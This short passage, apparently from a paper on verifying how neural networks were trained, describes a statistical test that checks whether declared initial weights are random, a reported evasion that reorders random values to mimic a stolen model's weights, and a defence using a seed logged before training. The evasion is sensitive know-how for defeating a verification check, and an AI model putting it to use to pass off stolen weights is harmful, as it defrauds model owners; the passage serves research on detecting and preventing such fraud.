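Jia and colleagues test statistically whether the initial weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. This detects weights that someone has already trained, even briefly. In their experiments, ResNet-20 failed the test after seven steps on average, and ResNet-50 after one. But Zhang and colleagues got around the test by drawing random values and arranging them to match the order of the stolen model's weights, with the largest value where the stolen model had its largest weight. Rearranging the values did not change their distribution.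 Recreating the initial weights from a seed that the developer logged before training prevents this, because the seed also fixes which value goes where.
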